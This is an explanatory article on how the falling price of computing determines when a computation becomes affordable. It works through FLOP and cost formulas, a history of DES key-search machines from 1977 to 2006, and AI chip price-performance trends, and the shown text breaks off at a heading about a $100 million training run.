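# The falling cost of compute: whether a computation feasible this year was feasible earlier at a higher price

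## The rule that compute gets cheaper, and how to calculate with it

Compute is computing work, or the hardware capacity to do it. Its price has fallen through most of the history of electronic computers, and forecasters have based a rule of thumb on this trend. If someone can afford a computation today, a richer buyer could have paid for it some years ago, and a poorer buyer will be able to pay for it some years from now. The rule helps answer questions about the past, such as how early a code-breaking attack or an AI system could have appeared. It also helps estimate when a university or a private person will be able to afford something that only a large company can afford now.

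*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which training an AI model to a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can do it. It also describes a "performance effect", in which the same investment buys a better model than before. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first, and is well ahead by the time a buyer with a moderate budget reaches it.

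That paper holds the level of performance fixed, while the rule in its plain form holds the type and number of operations fixed. The two give different results because of algorithmic progress, which is the discovery of methods that reach the same result with less compute. Better methods add to the savings from cheaper hardware, but only after someone discovers them. A rich buyer in an earlier year could have bought more machines but not a method that was still unknown.

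### Counting the work

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The similarly named FLOP/s measures speed as the number of FLOP a machine does each second.

In AI the computation of interest is usually a training run, the single long computation that sets a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) from data. Its training compute is the total number of operations it takes. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, gives a formula for estimating this from the hardware:

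operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real computation achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts it between 20% and 60% for training language models. Chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

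*Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculates the compute used for iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

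Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. For many language models, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The European Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates based on the model's design, like this one, differ from estimates based on the hardware by a factor of two at most, even when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs.

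Number precision, the number of bits that represent each number, complicates the calculation. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less exact; going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles a chip's speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. By that count, a new chip can offer many more FLOP per dollar partly because its operations are less precise. Anyone who prices an old computation on new machines, or a new computation on old ones, should use the machines' speed at the precision the computation needs.

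### From operations to dollars

The basic formula for cost is a division:

cost = total operations ÷ operations bought per dollar

Published data seldom give operations per dollar directly. They usually give price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar of hardware, in FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying this by the seconds of the machine's useful life and by utilisation gives operations per dollar. If useful life and utilisation stay roughly constant over the years, both measures grow at the same rate, and a forecaster can use one trend for the other. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* charts the price-performance of the GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once) that developers use to train AI. It adjusts for inflation, as any comparison across decades should, but it covers only purchase prices, not power, cooling or buildings.

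The cost of a run can mean three quite different sums of money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated all three in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, defining frontier models as those among the ten most compute-intensive when released.

The largest sum is the purchase price of the machines. By the study's estimates, the rest of the server adds about 64% to the price of the chips, and the network between servers raises that total by a further 23%, so a working cluster costs about twice as much as its chips alone. The machines used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy.

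OpenAI did not use up $800 million of hardware on GPT-4, since the machines remained available for other work. The amortised cost charges a run only for the value that the machines lose while it lasts. If price-performance grows by a factor g each year, the formula in Cottier and colleagues amounts to

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × ln(g)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and ln is the natural logarithm. They took g to be about 1.38, so a chip that is one year old has 72% of its original value. With energy added, the amortised cost of GPT-4 came to $40 million, a twentieth of the purchase price. The method has an odd consequence. Machines lose value in it only because newer machines do the same work for less, so if chips stopped getting cheaper, the hardware cost of a run would drop to zero. The authors left out hardware failures, which they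 judged small beside the effect of progress. That is reasonable while progress is fast.

The remaining convention, and the easiest to work with, is the rental price, which a customer pays to use someone else's chip for an hour. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, a later Nvidia product. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run costs $740,000. Each dollar buys half an hour, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the Commission's figures of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on public rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortisation. They regard the rental figures as too high for frontier developers, most of whom own their machines or have private deals.

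All three conventions price a computation, which is only part of a project. In the same study, experiments, failed attempts and other work around a model brought the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models examined closely, and their salaries do not fall when chips get cheaper.

### Moving a price through time

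Let C be the cost of a computation now, and let price-performance grow by a factor g each year. Then:

cost k years earlier = C × g^k

cost k years later = C ÷ g^k

A buyer with a smaller budget B can afford the computation once its cost has fallen to B, that is, after t years, where C ÷ g^t = B. Taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose g is 1.4, so a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. The doubling time is then ln(2) ÷ ln(1.4), or about 2.06 years, close to the 2.07 years that Epoch AI found for GPUs common in machine-learning research. A run that costs $10 million now would have cost $14 million a year earlier, about $54 million five years earlier and about $289 million ten years earlier. The same run would cost about $1.9 million in five years and about $350,000 in ten. A buyer with $1 million would have to wait about 6.8 years to afford it.

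The wait depends only on the ratio of C to B. Someone with a tenth of the price waits 6.8 years, whether the run costs $10 million or $10 billion, and someone with a hundredth waits only twice as long, 13.7 years. The formula assumes a fixed budget, but spending on frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of C, an estimate of training compute that is off by a factor of two moves the date by only about two years. An error in g matters more because it compounds. The table recalculates the $10 million run with slightly different values.

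| Yearly growth factor g | Doubling time | Cost 5 years earlier | Cost 10 years earlier | Wait for a buyer with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 years | $37 million | $138 million | 8.8 years |
| 1.4 | 2.1 years | $54 million | $289 million | 6.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | $76 million | $577 million | 5.7 years |

The price ten years back differs by a factor of four between the top and bottom rows. Both rows plausibly describe real chips, because Epoch AI estimates the growth since 2023 at 49% a year, while its earlier estimate for GPUs of all kinds implies about 33%.

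The choice of cost convention can matter more than either error. The purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was 20 times its amortised cost, and at g = 1.4 a factor of 20 corresponds to almost nine years. If an analyst projects the hourly rental cost of today's run backwards to find when an earlier buyer could have paid for a whole cluster, the purchase will look affordable years before it was. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for the economics of training over a long period, and purchase price for judging how much capital a newcomer needs. Purchase price is also the right starting point for years when nobody rented out suitable machines, though the buyer would still have owned something of value afterwards.

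### What Moore's law is about

People often justify the rule by citing Moore's law, which is narrower. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) considered how the cost of one component, such as a transistor, depends on how many components share a chip. For simple chips, adding components makes each one cheaper, since the same piece of silicon and the same package hold more of them. Beyond some point, too many chips come out defective, and the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component.

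In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore drew his line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended it to about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, and he expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

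Converting a manufacturing cost per component into a price per operation requires knowing how many components a processor needs for each operation, how fast they switch, how busy a program keeps them, what memory and networking cost, and how much profit the seller takes. Any of these can change while the component count keeps doubling. To compare its GPU data with Moore's law, Epoch AI had to assume that speed doubles along with transistor density. Moore said that machines like those of 1965 would become cheaper to build, but he gave no rate. The doubling he observed helps explain why compute became cheaper, but the value of g still has to come from data on prices and speeds.

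### When the rule holds

The formulas will give a figure for any year, including years in which nobody could have done the computation at any price. For the figure to mean anything, four conditions have to hold:

- Somebody knows the method. This is seldom in doubt in the forward direction, since people have already done the computation once. In the backward direction it can fail completely.
- Enough machines exist. The 370,000 chip-hours in the Commission's example could be one H100 running for 42 years or 1,000 of them running for about 15 days, and the formula for operations treats these as equal. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s, as Erben and colleagues note. The price of a single chip is a poor guide to the cost of an order larger than the factories can fill.
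- The work divides among the machines. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so a buyer with slower chips has to run more of them side by side to finish in the same time. If chips ten years ago cost the same as today's and had 1/29 of the speed, the buyer would have needed 29 times as many. Steps that must happen in sequence do not go faster with more chips.
- Prices are falling, so that g is greater than 1. At g = 1 the waiting time becomes infinite for anyone who cannot already pay. Below 1, a buyer who waits finds the computation further out of reach.

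The cases that follow test these conditions one by one, beginning with a search for the key to a cipher.

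## Breaking the DES cipher: one computation priced from 1977 to 2006

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US National Bureau of Standards proposed in 1975 and adopted in 1977 for the government's unclassified data. Banks and software companies also adopted it. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks using a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Someone who has an encrypted block and the original text can find the key by trying keys until one turns the text into that block. On average this takes half the keys, or 2⁵⁵ trials.

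Trying every DES key is an unusually clean test of the rule of falling prices, because the amount of work never changes and engineers priced it repeatedly over thirty years. The work divides among any number of chips, since each can search its own share of the keys. The method was obvious as soon as the bureau published the cipher, and no better one replaced it. By 1993 cryptographers knew cleverer attacks, but these needed about 2⁴⁷ blocks of encrypted text with known originals, and Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, still judged that trying every key was the most practical approach.

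### The prices in one unit

Price-performance here means keys tested per second for each dollar of the machine's price. Designers usually quote a search time instead, which can mislead, since some mean the average search, some the longest possible one (twice the average) and some a single lucky run. Starting from the chips avoids the problem:

keys per second per dollar = number of chips × keys per second per chip ÷ price

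In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a design usually described as a $20 million machine that finds a key a day. Diffie had presented it the year before at a workshop held by the bureau, and Meissner (1976) recorded the details in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*. A million chips would each test one key per microsecond, so a full search would take 20 hours and an average search 10. The machine would test 10¹² keys per second, or 50,000 keys per second per dollar. If "a key a day" is taken literally to mean 24 hours for the full search, the figure is about 42,000.

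Diffie put the cost at about $5,000 per key, which implies spreading the machine's purchase price over 4,000 searches, or four and a half years of continuous work. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* gives $50,000 per key for the same machine because it spreads the price over one year.

In 1993, Michael Wiener of the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research designed a DES-breaking machine in detail, down to the individual logic gates. The $1 million machine would have 57,600 chips, each testing 50 million keys a second, for a total of 2.88 × 10¹² keys per second, or 2.9 million keys per second per dollar. An average search would take 3.5 hours. He had no plans to build it. In *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, Wiener (1997) estimated that newer chips would make the machine six times as fast for the same price, or about 17 million keys per second per dollar.

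The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, did build a machine. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it was testing 92.6 billion keys a second when it found the key in a public contest in July 1998, after 56 hours. The final cost was well under $250,000. Taking $250,000 as the price gives 370,000 keys per second per dollar. The search was shorter than average because the machine found the key after trying 24.8% of the possibilities; an average search at that speed takes 4.5 days. Defects in the first chips made the machine up to three times slower on some problems.

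COPACOBANA, a machine that researchers in Germany presented in 2006, used 120 FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure). Each chip tested 400 million keys a second, for a total of 48 billion and an average search time of just under nine days. The machine cost about $10,000, which works out to 4.8 million keys per second per dollar. In *COPACOBANA*, its maker, SciEngines, later claimed an average search time of no more than a week.

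| Design | Status | Keys per second | Price | Keys per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | paper | 1 trillion | $20 million | 50,000 |
| Wiener, 1993 | paper | 2.9 trillion | $1 million, without design | 2.9 million |
| Wiener, 1997 | paper | 17 trillion | $1 million, without design | 17 million |
| EFF, 1998 | built | 93 billion | under $250,000, with design | 370,000 |
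| COPACOBANA, 2006 | built | 48 billion | about $10,000 | 4.8 million |

### Why the 1998 machine did worse than the 1993 design

On these figures, a dollar bought an eighth as much searching in 1998 as it would have in 1993, even though chips had not become worse.

Part of the gap is accounting. Wiener put development at a further $500,000, and including it lowers his figure to 1.9 million keys per second per dollar. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of the book in which the group published its plans, splits a budget of $210,000 into $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials. On materials alone the machine manages about 710,000, still only a quarter of the hardware-only figure for 1993. (The split is itself in some doubt, since Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes most of the expense as one-time research and design.)

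Each EFF chip tested 60 million keys a second, slightly more than Wiener had planned for his, so chip speed does not explain the rest. DES puts each block through 16 rounds of scrambling. Wiener's design gave each round its own circuit, as on an assembly line, so that a chip would finish testing one key every clock tick. EFF's chip had 24 simpler units, each of which took 16 ticks per key.

The difference was in the cost per installed chip. EFF's materials budget works out at about $85 for each of the 1,536 chips originally planned, including boards, power supplies and cabinets, while Wiener's comes to about $17. He assumed orders of at least 10,000 chips, while EFF's designers worked with batches of a few thousand. EFF acknowledged that spending more on design would have produced cheaper or faster chips. That would not have been worthwhile for a single machine, because there were no others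 to share the design cost. A commercial customer would have paid more than $250,000, because EFF relied on volunteers to write the control software and housed the boards in cabinets recycled from old Sun workstations.

How fast the search appears to have become cheaper therefore depends on which two prices are compared. From the paper design of 1977 to that of 1993, price-performance grew 58-fold, or 29% a year. From the machine of 1998 to that of 2006, it grew 13-fold, or 38% a year. COPACOBANA's $10,000 probably leaves out its designers' time. If so, the fairer comparison is with the cost of EFF's materials alone, which lowers the growth to 27% a year. These rates are not adjusted for inflation, so real growth was somewhat faster. Comparing the 1993 design with the 2006 machine, however, gives only 4% a year, which would suggest that progress had almost stopped.

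Every machine tried every key, but some of the gains also came from better circuits for doing so. Wiener compared his design with a proposal based on a 1992 chip and found that, for the same $1 million, the machine using that chip would be 55 times slower, mainly because the chip cost far more and was not pipelined. If computation per dollar grows 40% a year, a factor of 55 equals about twelve years of falling prices, but the two proposals were made only a year apart.

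### The dispute over the 1977 price

In August 1976, 20 people from industry, universities, research organisations and other government agencies met at the bureau's workshop to estimate the cost of a key-search machine. According to Meissner, they argued mostly about the chip. Diffie and Hellman needed one that cost $10 and tested a key every microsecond. Engineers answered that a chip made with the cheap technology of the day would take 40 microseconds per key. At that speed, a million chips would need 33 days for the full search instead of the 20 hours Diffie had promised.

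Diffie replied that silicon-on-sapphire, a faster and more expensive manufacturing process, could reach the required speed. A participant from Motorola thought that only RCA could supply such chips in quantity, and not for another four or five years. An order of a million would also probably cost closer to $100 a chip than $10.

The bureau concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. It estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million, with chips at $50 each, and would draw 12 megawatts including cooling, compared with the 400 kilowatts Diffie expected. The workshop gave this machine a 10% to 20% chance of success. It gave a 60% chance of success to a smaller machine made of fast conventional chips, which would cost $13.5 million, finish the full search in three months and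 be ready by 1982. The smaller machine would test about 740 keys a second per dollar, roughly a seventieth of what Diffie and Hellman claimed.

Judging by later designs, Diffie and Hellman's price was probably too low for its date, and the bureau's was much too high by the time it was supposed to apply. Clayton lists a chip that Frank Hoornaert and two colleagues designed in 1984, which would test 1.13 million keys a second, close to the speed assumed in 1977. They put its price at $40, which gives about 28,000 keys per second per dollar before paying for boards, power or assembly. Seven years after the original claim, a detailed design still offered less speed per dollar. In 1993 Wiener could have matched the speed of the bureau's $72 million machine with about $350,000 of hardware, plus the $500,000 for development.

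Estimates could also change while the chips stayed the same. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword*, recalled that in 1975 he first estimated $650 million for a machine that took a week. By the time he and Hellman had finished, the estimate was $20 million and a day, an improvement of more than 200-fold in price and time combined. He also mentions Robert Jueneman's 1981 forecast that by 1985 a $500,000 machine would find a key every hour. That is 20 million keys per second per dollar, about four times what COPACOBANA achieved in 2006.

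### What an intelligence agency could have paid for

If the price in the late 1970s was in the tens of millions, a government could have broken DES two decades before a non-profit did. At the workshop, Diffie said the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had the means to build his machine. In 1998, EFF reasoned from the NSA's budget and mission that the agency must have started building such machines many years earlier, and guessed that it was on its fourth or fifth generation of them.

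The arithmetic of falling prices makes the first of these claims plausible. Projecting EFF's $250,000 back 21 years gives $62 million if price-performance grows by 30% a year, and $293 million if it grows by 40%. Either sum is out of the question for a charity and possible for a large state. (People have since argued along the same lines that states could have trained language models early.)

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM, which designed the cipher, that a reduced key size was sufficient. It also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and that most of the scientists consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years. The summary does not mention any NSA machine for searching keys. Clayton calls EFF's machine the first key-search hardware that anyone has acknowledged building, and says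 only that major governments are "predicted" to have had their own.

Officials testified to Congress in 1997 and 1998 that the search was impractical. At a closed hearing in June 1997, whose transcript came out a month later, William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a House committee that law enforcement had no brute-force solution. EFF concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent, because their estimates assumed ordinary computers, which are badly suited to DES. The engineers of 1976 already knew this, having estimated that a modified supercomputer costing around $10 million would need between 23 and 91 years for the full search. But Crowell was talking about what the police could do, and parts of the published transcript are blacked out, so his testimony doesn't settle what the NSA owned. The agency's silence doesn't settle it either, since an agency that could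 read DES messages would have had good reason to keep that secret. It is fair to infer that the NSA could have paid for a DES-cracking machine, at least by the 1980s, but that it did so remains a guess.

### Who bought an earlier date

The strongest evidence that a computation was feasible earlier at a higher price comes from the two machines that people built. EFF spent up to 25 times what COPACOBANA cost and broke DES eight years earlier, with a machine about twice as fast.

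The only evidence for dates before 1998 comes from designs. At the prices Wiener gives, hardware as fast as EFF's machine would have cost about $32,000 in 1993, or somewhat more if the chip maker charged extra for a small order, plus $500,000 for development. A buyer could therefore have had the machine five years earlier for a little over twice the price. Many companies could have afforded that, though nobody is known to have built one. Diffie reports a remark that a single director at Wiener's own firm could have hidden the sum in their budget.

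The first public search succeeded in June 1997 without anyone buying a machine. Volunteers lent time on up to 14,000 computers a day across the internet and won a contest by finding a key in about three months. Diffie points out that this method is unsuitable for routine codebreaking, because the codebreaker neither owns nor controls the computers and cannot keep the work private.

EFF claimed no new ideas for its machine and wrote that others could have built a very similar one five or ten years earlier, though it would have been slower or more expensive. EFF built the machine when it did because officials were telling Congress that the search was impractical, and a detailed design published in 1993 had not changed many minds. The work still took about eighteen months. By then, a moderately rich buyer had been able to afford such a machine for years, so the timing depended on when someone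 had a reason to pay for one.

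## AI chips: how fast the price of computing has fallen

Hundreds of AI chips have a published speed and a known price, whereas the prices for breaking DES came from five designs over thirty years. Even so, the earlier estimates of growth in GPU price-performance that Epoch AI collected range from 17% to 58% a year, because the analysts looked at different chips, counted different kinds of arithmetic and used different prices. Anyone estimating what a computation would cost in a different year has to pick the growth rate that suits that computation.

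### Averages over the catalogue

Epoch AI's study covered 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For machine-learning GPUs the doubling time was 2.07 years, but that estimate is based on only 26 models, which researchers had used to train well-known systems. For the 57 models with the most speed per dollar in a given month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, or growth of 26% a year.

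The figure for machine-learning GPUs is the least certain, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI also suspected that part of the faster growth came from changes in what laboratories bought. The GPUs in older experiments were average value for their time, while those in the latest experiments were among the best on the market. Switching from average chips to good ones gives a laboratory a one-time gain in computing per dollar, even if chips are not improving. Epoch AI therefore considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years more reliable.

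*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a later estimate that is close to that. For this estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the cost of each chip includes a share of the surrounding hardware. It also adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices.

### What buyers got for their money

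An average over the catalogue gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that sold in the millions. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI weighted each chip by its sales. For each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums cover the 24 chips for which Epoch AI had price and sales data. The result is the performance an average dollar bought in that quarter. Prices are for the chip alone, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving its precision, for example from 16 bits to 8, scores the same.

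The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%.

The average rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, shows the average alongside the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

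| Quarter | Spending on these chips | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share spent on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | none |
| Spring 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0.98 | none |
| Late 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | $42.9 billion | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 79% |

The H100's price fell only slightly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Average performance per dollar rose mainly because buyers switched to newer chips. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2024, and the GB300 offered about a third more than the GB200 in 2025. Growth slowed once most spending had moved to Blackwell, and the average rose by less than 3% in the last quarter of 2025.

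These steps matter most when the projection covers only a year or two. Chips bought in 2025 provided on average 91% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2024, which provided 23% more than those bought in 2023. The computing power that $100 million bought in 2025 would therefore have cost $191 million in 2024 and $235 million in 2023. The trend of 49% a year gives $149 million for 2024, which is far too low, and $222 million for 2023, which is nearly right.

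The 49% figure also depends on how the trend is drawn. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted line rises faster because the long flat stretch at the start puts it about 22% below the actual figure for early 2023. For a projection across the whole period, 40% is the better figure.

The data make the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use look like better value, relative to Nvidia's, than they are. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 on the table's scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI priced the Google and Amazon chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, but priced Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes a high profit margin. Google did pay the low price, but outside customers could only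 rent its chips, at rates that included Google's own margin. Google has since begun to sell TPUs directly, though the data do not yet include those sales. Excluding Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would lower the average for late 2025 by only about 6%, because most of the money went to Nvidia.

Prices also depend on the buyer's country. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, mainly for countries under US export controls. In early 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which scored 0.32, compared with 1.73 for the GB200. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, that gap equals just over four years of progress.

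All these scores use the peak speeds on the makers' specification sheets. Growth for real programs can differ, because utilisation changes with the software, model design, memory and network between the chips. Peak speed can also understate progress. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

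### How much comes from lower precision

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at launch in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, an increase of 49% a year over nine years.

The 200-fold figure matches a comparison of the P100's 16-bit arithmetic with the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic, adjusted for the number of bits. No single kind of arithmetic became 200 times faster. Epoch AI's list of chip speeds and NVIDIA's published specifications for a rack of 72 GB300s can be used to separate the parts of this increase.

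| Kind of arithmetic | P100, trillion operations per second | GB300, trillion operations per second | Speed ratio | Ratio per dollar | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 9.3 | 83 | 9 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 16-bit | 19 | 2,500 | 130 | 24 | 42% |
| 16-bit then, 4-bit now, adjusted for bits | 19 | 15,000 | 200 | 37 | 49% |
| 16-bit then, 4-bit now, all operations equal | 19 | 15,000 | 790 | 144 | 74% |

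For a developer who used 16-bit numbers in 2016 and still needs them, computing has become 24 times cheaper. Moving to 4 bits raises this to 37 times on Epoch AI's measure, or 144 times if every operation counts the same. Work that needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has become only 1.6 times cheaper. Our World in Data's chart counts only 32-bit operations, so it can miss much of the gain for developers who have moved to lower precision.

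The GB300 improved on the GB200 only in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds were unchanged, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that the 4-bit speed rose by half, from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 32%, so the price must have risen by about 13%. A buyer who trains models in 16-bit arithmetic therefore paid about 13% more for the same speed, but got more memory.

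### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits separate exponential trends for each precision, using data on 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per year, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 62% | 41% |
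| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 51% | 31% |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few 64-bit units | 3.79 years | 20% | 5% |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 23% | 8% |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 15% | |

For chips with many 64-bit units, the 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 years.

The last column is lower than the one before it because newer chips cost more. If speed grows 62% a year and price 15%, speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.62 ÷ 1.15, or about 41% a year. The price of each year's best chip rose faster, by 23% a year.

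The prices are the weakest part of this study. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so the study leaves out about a third of the GPUs from its estimates of growth in computing per dollar. The study also doesn't adjust for inflation. Doing so would raise the per-dollar growth rates by a few percentage points.

Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth in computing speed per dollar than Epoch AI had. Their estimate for 16-bit arithmetic is 41% a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier 30%; for 32-bit arithmetic the estimates are close, at 31% and 30%. They give two reasons for the differences. Epoch AI included about 170 devices from many makers, some of which few people use. It also treated ordinary processing units and tensor cores as separate trends. Tensor cores are circuits for multiplying matrices, which is most of the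 work in training a neural network. Nvidia added them in 2017, and 16-bit speed jumped. Separate trends leave out that jump, but Del Sozzo and colleagues included it by using the fastest circuit available at each date.

Theirs is the better choice for pricing an AI training run in an earlier year, because 2016 hardware had no tensor cores. It is less suitable for forecasts, because chip makers can't repeat the gain from introducing tensor cores.

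Their 32-bit figure needs a similar caution because, from 2020 on, it relies on TF32, which Nvidia's tensor cores use in place of full 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists TF32 as a 19-bit format. A program that needs all 32 bits can't use TF32, so it benefits only from the slow growth of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Comparing speeds measured at different precisions gives much higher growth rates. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPU performance for AI grows far faster than Moore's law. In 2024 Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip. The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with "sparsity", a technique that doubles the peak speed when at least two in every four numbers are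 zero. Going from 16 bits to 4 typically accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, leaving a gain of about 130-fold, or 84% a year, before allowing for the B200's higher price.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that precision cannot keep falling. Two more halvings would reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit. They also doubt that their own, slower trends will continue, because larger chips made of several pieces and lower precision may both bring diminishing returns.

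### Computations limited by memory or precision

A chip can only work on numbers that have arrived from its memory. The rate at which data moves between the two is the memory bandwidth, and the time a computation takes is at least the larger of two quantities:

operations ÷ operations per second

bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

When a program multiplies large matrices, it uses each number many times after fetching it, so the chip usually spends more time on arithmetic than on moving data. But when it adds two long lists of numbers, it uses each number only once, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

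Memory bandwidth limits more and more computations, because arithmetic has sped up faster than memory. A P100 could move about 0.73 trillion bytes a second, so a program had to do 26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic for each byte it moved to keep the chip busy. A GB300 moves 8 trillion bytes a second, and a program has to do more than 300 operations per byte. Bandwidth grew 11-fold between the two chips while the price grew 5.5-fold, so a computation limited by bandwidth became only twice as cheap in nine years, compared with 24 times for 16-bit arithmetic. Bandwidth per dollar therefore grew 8% a year, the same as the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found across Nvidia's whole range.

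Lower precision helps here too, since the same bandwidth delivers four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. But the results are less accurate, and converting the numbers takes extra work. Del Sozzo and colleagues also warn that a shortage of memory chips is likely to widen the gap between arithmetic and memory.

Computations that need 64-bit numbers, as many in scientific computing do, have become more expensive on Nvidia's latest chips. A rack of 72 GB200s performs 2,880 trillion 64-bit operations a second, according to Nvidia, or 40 trillion per chip. The GB300 performs 1.4 trillion and has a higher price, so it delivers less than a thirtieth as much 64-bit arithmetic per dollar as the GB200. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia has used the space on the chip for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers want.

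A trend based on AI chips is of little help in predicting when a 64-bit program will become affordable. A scientist with such a program would not buy a GB300, because older Nvidia chips are faster at 64-bit arithmetic, and AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's.

### A $100 million run in earlier years

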